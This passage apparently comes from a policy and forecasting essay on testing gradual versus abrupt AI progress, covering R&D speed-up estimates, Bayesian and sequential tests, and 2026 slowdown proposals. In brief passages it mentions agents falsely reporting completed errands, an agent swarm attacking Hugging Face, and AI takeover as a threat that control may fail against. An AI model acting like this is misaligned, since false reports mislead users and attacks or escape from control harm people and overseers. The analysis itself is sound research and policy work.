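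This does not test the exact prediction. Under the quoted passage, tests in which people give up nothing do not count, and tests in which they give up a £20 bonus to charity are doubtful because people often donate willingly. The same doubt applies to a £1 bonus. AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up a median of ten months later, and the donation effect was undetectable after four and a half months.

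The study does weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute machines' superiority at chess largely to speed, and they expected persuasion to be different. Hackenburg and colleagues found that speed mattered a great deal in persuasion too. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. At least in writing, persuasion seems to depend partly on how much one writes, and people were nowhere near the limit of what was possible.

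The exact test would be unethical because it would mean persuading volunteers to harm themselves. Fraud records might be the closest substitute, but victims often don't know whether a person or a machine wrote to them, and there is no group of trained human fraudsters to compare with. This half of the prediction should therefore come off the list. A usable replacement would have people decide whether to give larger sums of money they had earned themselves to a cause they had said beforehand they didn't want to support.

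### An assistant that works out of the box

In his published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is one of the better tests proposed because it directly tests his claim that AI has to learn each setting from real use. If one assistant could handle travel, tax forms and shopping for a new user without special preparation, that claim would be in doubt.

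Failure would be weaker evidence than success, though, because both camps allowed in their joint statement that AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. It might, for instance, get lost on the website and then falsely report a booking. With the probabilities in the table, a working assistant would raise a 25% belief in the abrupt view to 63%, while its absence would lower that belief only to 21%.

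The word "works" needs a numerical definition. Suppose independent testers give an assistant 100 ordinary errands on websites it has not been adapted to, and pass it if it fails at most once. A system that succeeds 99% of the time passes that test about 74% of the time, and one that succeeds 95% of the time passes about 4% of the time. Ten errands would be far too few, because the 95% system would fail at most once in about nine out of ten such tests. The testers should also count false reports of success separately, because a user who doesn't know that an errand failed won't know to redo it, and might arrive at the airport without a ticket.

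People will also disagree about what counts as "customisation". A company could write special connections to the 500 most popular websites and present the result as general. To catch this, the testers would have to pick the sites themselves and keep them secret until the test.

Narayanan's window closes in December 2026, and nobody appears to have claimed a pass under conditions like these. The nearest evidence concerns specialist work, where OpenAI's automated research intern still needed frequent human help. Narayanan, Kapoor and Stephan Rabanser wrote a February 2026 paper on measuring the gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably. People who expect gradual change may therefore be able to supply the measure, but those who expect abrupt change would have to accept it before the test.

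### Research that outruns its inputs

Faster AI progress does not by itself separate the views, because companies keep buying chips and hiring researchers, and under both views more inputs should produce more progress. Evidence for the abrupt view would have to show a speed-up that remains after accounting for the added chips and researchers.

How much of a speedup can be credited to AI depends on λ, the exponent that describes how far extra researchers and computers duplicate one another's work. Suppose a company triples both its research computing and its research staff, and its progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace. If λ is 0.5, the added inputs alone would give 3^0.5, or about 1.73 times the old pace, which leaves a factor of 1.1 for AI. If λ is 0.25, the inputs account for a factor of only 1.32, which leaves 1.44 for AI. Both calculations ignore the tendency of ideas to get harder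 to find, and including it would raise AI's factor. Two careful analysts with the same records could therefore reach opposite conclusions, so they should agree on λ, or on a range for it, before they look at the records.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. METR's November estimate put Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The two findings may not conflict, because METR's interval includes values above and below two, and establishing a sustained doubling requires more than one measurement. But a threshold of two is now a poor choice, because the best estimate is so close to it that the result would depend on how the evaluators round.

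A better threshold lies where the views' forecasts are furthest apart. If something in the research process limits R&D uplift, the pace should level off below about two, as it does in the slow run of the toy model. Otherwise it should go well past three. Someone who holds the abrupt view and expects companies to automate their researchers in 2027 can't easily reject a threshold of three by the end of that year. That threshold also leaves room for measurement error on either side.

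The measurement is the weak point. The 20% error rate in the table may be generous, given the redactions in METR's report and the lower figure for all developers' models.

### Open-ended research

Most impressive AI results so far are answers to questions that someone else set and a computer can check. Open-ended research also requires choosing what to try, noticing when a result is uninteresting and deciding when to stop. If AI can't do these things, people remain a bottleneck in the self-improvement loop that the abrupt view relies on. If it can, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the field is nowhere near recursive self-improvement becomes hard to defend.

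The closest thing to a direct test is a pair of case studies by Kirgis and colleagues. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions from two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers rejected the results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor presented the work in their newsletter in August under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

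Two rejections are weak evidence that agents rarely produce acceptable work. The probability of two in a row would be 25% if agents produced acceptable work half the time, and about 90% if they did so one time in twenty. The case studies therefore favour the lower rate by 3.6 to 1. However, they describe the agents of mid-2026, and models have changed since. METR's November results on open-ended tasks, which cover newer systems, also favour a low rate.

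The judges in the case studies knew that an agent had done the work, and they had already answered the question themselves. Neither is a serious flaw in a pilot, but a test meant to persuade opponents should avoid both. Reviewers could receive a mix of papers by agents and junior researchers on the same questions, without knowing who wrote each one, and mark each as acceptable or not. Including human papers is essential because reviewers also reject many of those.

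This is the most useful candidate in the table after accounting for judging errors, and also one of the easiest to arrange. Narayanan and Kapoor are already involved in CRUX, a project launched in April 2026 to evaluate AI on long, messy tasks. AI Futures Project forecasters could take part by naming half of the reviewers and stating in advance what acceptance rate they expect and by what date. A pass would not be enough to establish the abrupt view, since slow experiments might still hold up an agent that can do acceptable research.

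### High-stakes use without new workflows

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that slow diffusion would remain the norm in high-consequence tasks, partly because of regulation. The AI Futures Project answered with the case of Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network. In 2025 the company released an untested update, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours. The company briefly withdrew Grok, then restored it, and people kept asking it factual questions.

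The case shows that a company will rush to deploy a faulty product. It is weaker evidence against a prediction about tasks such as diagnosing patients or controlling aircraft, where a mistake harms someone immediately and somebody is liable. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives a better example, the US armed forces, which it says already use AI widely and have asked Anthropic for unrestricted access to its leading model for all lawful purposes. But the request doesn't show how many decisions the military hands over to AI, and outsiders can't see whether officers still check the output.

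The main difficulty with this candidate is that some AI use is invisible. A doctor who privately asks a chatbot about a patient is using AI in a high-stakes setting without any new workflow, and no hospital record will show it. Surveys catch some of this use, but the results depend on the question asked, as they did in the surveys of American doctors. "Redesigned" is also hard to define, because almost any organisation that buys software changes some procedure.

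The joint statement also narrows the gap between the views. All six authors accepted that AI might still be unfit in 2029 for settings that need very high assurance, but expected it to be reliable enough wherever a person can check the work. Neither side would therefore be surprised if AI were quickly adopted for work that people can check.

Worse, a yes would be evidence against the gradual view without being strong evidence for the abrupt one. Law, medicine and the army could all adopt AI within two years while AI research went on at its usual pace. Comparing only the two views leaves out that future and would treat it as support for the abrupt view. A question like this one belongs in a separate test of how fast technology spreads, with its own pair of hypotheses.

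### The metrics the two camps promised

In their joint statement in Asterisk, the six writers called for metrics that would distinguish their two futures before either arrived, and said they were "continuing to collaborate on the creation of such metrics". A year later, they do not seem to have published a joint list. The Forecasting Research Institute's experience suggests that the delay may have little to do with a lack of goodwill. Its 22 paid participants worked with moderators for two months and found nothing that closed more than about a twentieth of the gap between their views.

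Under the joint statement, a reader asked the AI 2027 camp whether AI would still be a normal technology if, by 2027, it handled 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research, including most of the engineering, while people still supplied the ideas. That question is a good place to start. By Amdahl's law, automating 65% of the work makes the whole at most about 2.9 times as fast. According to the joint statement, partial automation will speed research up, but "not dramatically so". One camp could call a 2.9-fold speedup undramatic and the other could call it the early part of the steep climb, so the list of observations has to begin with both camps writing down how large a speedup counts as dramatic.

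## Combining weak evidence and acting before it is decisive

No single observation is likely to settle the argument soon, so anyone weighing the two views has to combine many weak ones. If twelve independent observations each had a likelihood ratio of 1.3 in favour of the abrupt view, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1.3¹², or about 23. That would raise a 25% belief in the abrupt view to 89%.

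Twelve weak observations are unlikely to all favor the same view, though. If an observation has a 65% chance of happening under the abrupt view and a 50% chance under the gradual view, it multiplies the odds of the abrupt view by 1.3 if it happens and by 0.7 if it doesn't. Even if the abrupt view is right, twelve such observations will all happen less than 1% of the time, and a typical set of twelve will multiply the odds by only about 1.7.

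### Many symptoms of one cause

Evidence adds up even more slowly when the observations move together. If n observations are equally correlated, with correlation ρ, they are worth this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula assumes bell-shaped errors and the same correlation under both views. The table applies it to twelve observations, each with a ratio of 1.3.

| Correlation | Independent observations they are worth | Combined ratio | A 25% belief becomes |
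|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 23 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 35% |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand observations would be worth less than two independent ones.

Benchmark scores, revenue and adoption are correlated because a strong new model tends to raise all three. Suppose a strong generation of models has a 60% chance of arriving next year under the abrupt view and 50% under the gradual view. If it arrives, each figure independently has a 90% chance of rising sharply, and otherwise 30%. Each rise then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favor of the abrupt view. Multiplying the three ratios as if the rises were unrelated gives 1.33, but the correct ratio for all three together is 1.19. Adding more such figures could never push it above 1.2, because they are only evidence of whether a strong generation arrived.

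Reports can share a source in the same way. In autumn 2026, three estimates appeared of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The blogger thezvi lists at least 1.5 from the document published with Opus 5.5, about 1.7 from the one for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 from METR. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher than 1.7 because it included unreleased models. The estimates mostly come from one company's scores, extended as new models came in. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts then used METR's result, so treating all four as separate evidence would mean counting much the same data four times.

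### How long a sequential test takes

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when to stop collecting evidence. In his sequential test, the analyst multiplies the likelihood ratios as they arrive and stops when the product crosses one of two thresholds. To keep the chance of each kind of mistake near 5%, the analyst accepts the abrupt view at 19 and the gradual view at 1/19, and keeps collecting evidence in between. The analyst has to set the thresholds in advance, but not the number of observations.

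The average number needed, if the abrupt view is right, is about 3.8 bits divided by the expected information in each observation.

| Chance under the abrupt and gradual views | Bits per observation | Observations needed | Time at one a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 0.03 | 132 | 11 years |
| 65% and 50% | 0.07 | 58 | 5 years |
| 40% and 10%, judges wrong one time in ten | 0.22 | 17 | 17 months |
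| 30% and 3%, perfect judges | 0.67 | 6 | 6 months |

Assuming one independent observation a month is optimistic, because new generations of models arrive every few months at best. With one observation a quarter, every time in the last column would be three times as long.

Abrupt scenarios leave less time than that. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement perhaps less than a year away. In the toy model of takeoff, the slow and fast runs are identical until March 2027, so no test can separate them before then. After that, the evidence gets stronger every month. If evaluators inside the company measured R&D uplift every month to within a factor of 1.5, the test would end on average around August 2027, six or seven months before the fast run goes to infinity. With staff surveys, accurate to within a factor of three, it would end on average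 in November, less than four months before that point. Both dates assume that each month's error is independent, which is optimistic when the same people answer the same survey.

Someone who initially gave the abrupt view a 25% probability would give it 86% by the time the test ended. That is a sensible standard for a scientific paper, but a government may have reason to act much sooner.

### The evidence dilemma

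The International AI Safety Report, an assessment for governments chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or useless, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late.

How much evidence people need before acting depends on how much harm each error would do. If acting unnecessarily causes a loss of 1 unit, and acting in time prevents a loss of 4 units when the abrupt view is right, then acting is worthwhile when the probability of the abrupt view exceeds 20%. If acting prevents a loss of only 1 unit, perhaps because rivals evade the measure, the threshold rises to 50%. People can therefore agree on the forecast and disagree about the policy, or the reverse.

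We can use the same numbers to work out when it is worth waiting for more evidence. With a 25% belief, acting now has an expected loss of 0.75 and never acting has an expected loss of 1. The 60/50 observation has no value here, because belief stays above the 20% needed to justify acting whichever way it turns out. An observation with probabilities of 40% and 5% could change the decision. Waiting for it reduces the expected loss to 0.64 if late action works as well as early action. If late action prevents only half the loss, waiting raises the expected loss to 0.84, so acting at once is better.

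LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, recommends preserving options under this kind of uncertainty. It assumes that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that its benefits and risks are deeply uncertain, and that some government oversight will inevitably be needed. A government that builds expertise and legal powers early can decide later how to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept the uncertainty but scrutinize which powers the government was getting.

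### The case for acting before proof

People who expect abrupt change argue that the evidence will become clear only when little time remains. In an earlier talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the speaker guesses that software progress might become ten times faster once AI can fully automate AI research. Bottlenecks might prevent this, but the speaker finds none decisive and thinks the speedup might coincide with extremely dangerous new capabilities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) makes the milder claim that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions are ready.

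The fullest statement came from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He said that progress had been drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He didn't claim to have proved this, but he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

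He also said he had seen little sense in earlier calls to slow down because models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, so nobody could have used the time well. But current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. On this argument, a delay does little good if it comes too early or too late.

The argument has weak points. METR reported no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae notes that METR is not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during its work. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that factors other than AI probably contributed more to the acceleration of late 2025. Amodei also leads a company that benefits from looking responsible. When Anthropic suggested a global slowdown mechanism in June, the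 mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was a genuine call.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor give their fullest answer to such proposals in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted that AI's economic effects would be slow but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action.

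They grant Thompson that slow diffusion offers no protection against misuse. A hospital needs years to reorganise around a new tool, while an attacker can use it without reorganising. Misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. Their case for resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, therefore doesn't depend on a gradual forecast, and evidence about the speed of AI's economic effects has little bearing on it.

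Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a measure needs stronger justification the more it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Their main example of the effort involved is nuclear non-proliferation, which took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a real physical bottleneck. AI has no such bottleneck. They think rival states can match the leading models within months, so a government serious about keeping capabilities scarce would have to control open models, then public access to closed ones, and eventually the publication of research. They ask anyone who proposes restrictions to say where the restrictions would stop.

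Narayanan and Kapoor point to earlier overreach. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalised putting bomb-making information on the internet. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. Programs that find security holes by bombarding software with inputs have outperformed people for years. Anyone can download them, and defenders have made them standard tools. Narayanan and Kapoor want the same defensive approach for AI, with security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and screening of orders for synthetic biological material. They admit that the change won't be painless and that governments have done little so far.

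Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned the probabilities themselves in their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Under the decision rule above, if the possible loss is a million times the cost of acting, a probability of one in a million is enough to justify acting, and nobody can tell one in a million from one in a hundred million. The objection is much weaker against a forecast that AI research will speed up, since evaluators can measure that, even if badly.

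The abrupt camp's best reply to the case for resilience is that defences take time to build. If AI improves at 1.9 times its old pace, a city that takes two years to secure its hospitals will face what used to be nearly four years of progress. Better defences against criminals also do little about a system that is improving itself inside one company, which is the danger the abrupt camp worries about most. The gradual camp replies that restrictions provide time without ensuring that anyone uses it. If one technical breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train, a society that had relied on restrictions would be hit harder. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that holding models back for a short time can help defenders prepare, so the two sides disagree mainly about what governments should have to give up to gain that time.

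### What both camps signed

The joint statement in Asterisk lists policies that all six authors considered sensible in either future. They want developers of leading models to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe a system is safe. Independent auditors should test systems during training and at its end, and whistleblowers and outside researchers should have legal protection. Governments should hire people who can track AI's capabilities and diffusion. Current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions.

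The two groups still disagree about control. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think that control methods will fail as AI becomes superhuman, so they consider solving alignment essential. They might also hand important decisions to AI once someone has rigorously shown that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor trust control more and expect people to stay in charge.

Most of these policies would also produce better evidence about the forecast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. In a public report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling its pace of research. METR could read a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Only an auditor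 could have told outsiders how close the figure was to two. Government staff who track diffusion could similarly collect figures on depth of use, which are scarcer than counts of firms using AI.

The rule against autonomous control is less useful as evidence, though under it people could still record how often they overrule the machine. That record would be a running measure of reliability, which the gradual camp says benchmarks miss.

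Measures for transparency, auditing and protecting safety research cost little if the gradual view is right. Someone who thinks they would cost a twentieth of the loss they could prevent should support them if the abrupt view seems more than about 5% likely. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May that the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of them.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

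That summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability is developed, and suggests that domestic rules could come before an international agreement. Amodei's September essay proposed putting outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordinating among democracies, then seeking an agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

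The proposals have become more specific since October. On 18 November Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that companies disclose how they use their computing power, auditors check the figures, and research on capabilities get no more than 15% of it. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their illustrative disclosure, a company spends 64% of its computing power on such research. If progress rises with the square root of computing power, cutting the share to 15% halves the pace, so a year's work takes two, which is consistent with their estimate. If progress responds more weakly, with an exponent of 0.25, the same cap adds only about five months. Larsen and Dean say that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something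 more durable.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not say what the first limit should be. On 30 November OpenAI endorsed limits on how far AI may surpass people and, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports, decided to publish its perplexity results over time. Outsiders could then track results that OpenAI had kept private for commercial reasons.

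The same day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five principles: risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and blocks on models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the speed limit would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model could help build its successors, except in safety work.

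This waiting period would act as a minimum generation time, which in Ord's analysis rules out a singularity. The table applies three possible minimums to the earlier example, in which capability doubles with each new model and goes to infinity after 40 months if there is no minimum.

| Minimum time per generation | First matters after | Growth in capability per year from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 months | 17-fold |
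| 60 days | 35 months | 68-fold |
| 14 days | 39 months | About 70 million-fold |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it, and that Amodei thinks even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. In this example, though, 14 days would make almost no difference until the last month. The longer waits would slow growth earlier, but it would still be very fast. A company might also get around them by releasing many small improvements, none of them "much more capable" than the last.

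Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei told readers no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. It describes these steps as experiments, so they are not binding. They are also weak evidence about the forecast, since Anthropic would take them if it expected abrupt change or if it wanted to reassure regulators and new shareholders after its stock market debut on 19 November.

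By Narayanan and Kapoor's three criteria, Amodei's proposed law is less extraordinary than the measures they criticised in May. It is precautionary, but Congress would pass it in the normal way, and its speed limit would apply to the companies whose own systems create the risk. The compulsory tests for misuse, with power to block a release, are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. Amodei also leaves open their question about where the restrictions would stop, because he named no threshold values and would have a government agency set them.

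The usual objection to slowing American AI development is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. They would have less to copy if American AI slowed, so the author expects limits on computing power to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that rivals catch up within months is therefore a stronger argument against trying to keep finished models scarce than against slowing their development.

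Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, yet strongly agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a floor that states can exceed. He and Amodei estimate the danger very differently but can still back much of the same bill. Passing one depends on Congress, where the Democrats won both houses in November, and on Trump, who has opposed broad restrictions on AI development.
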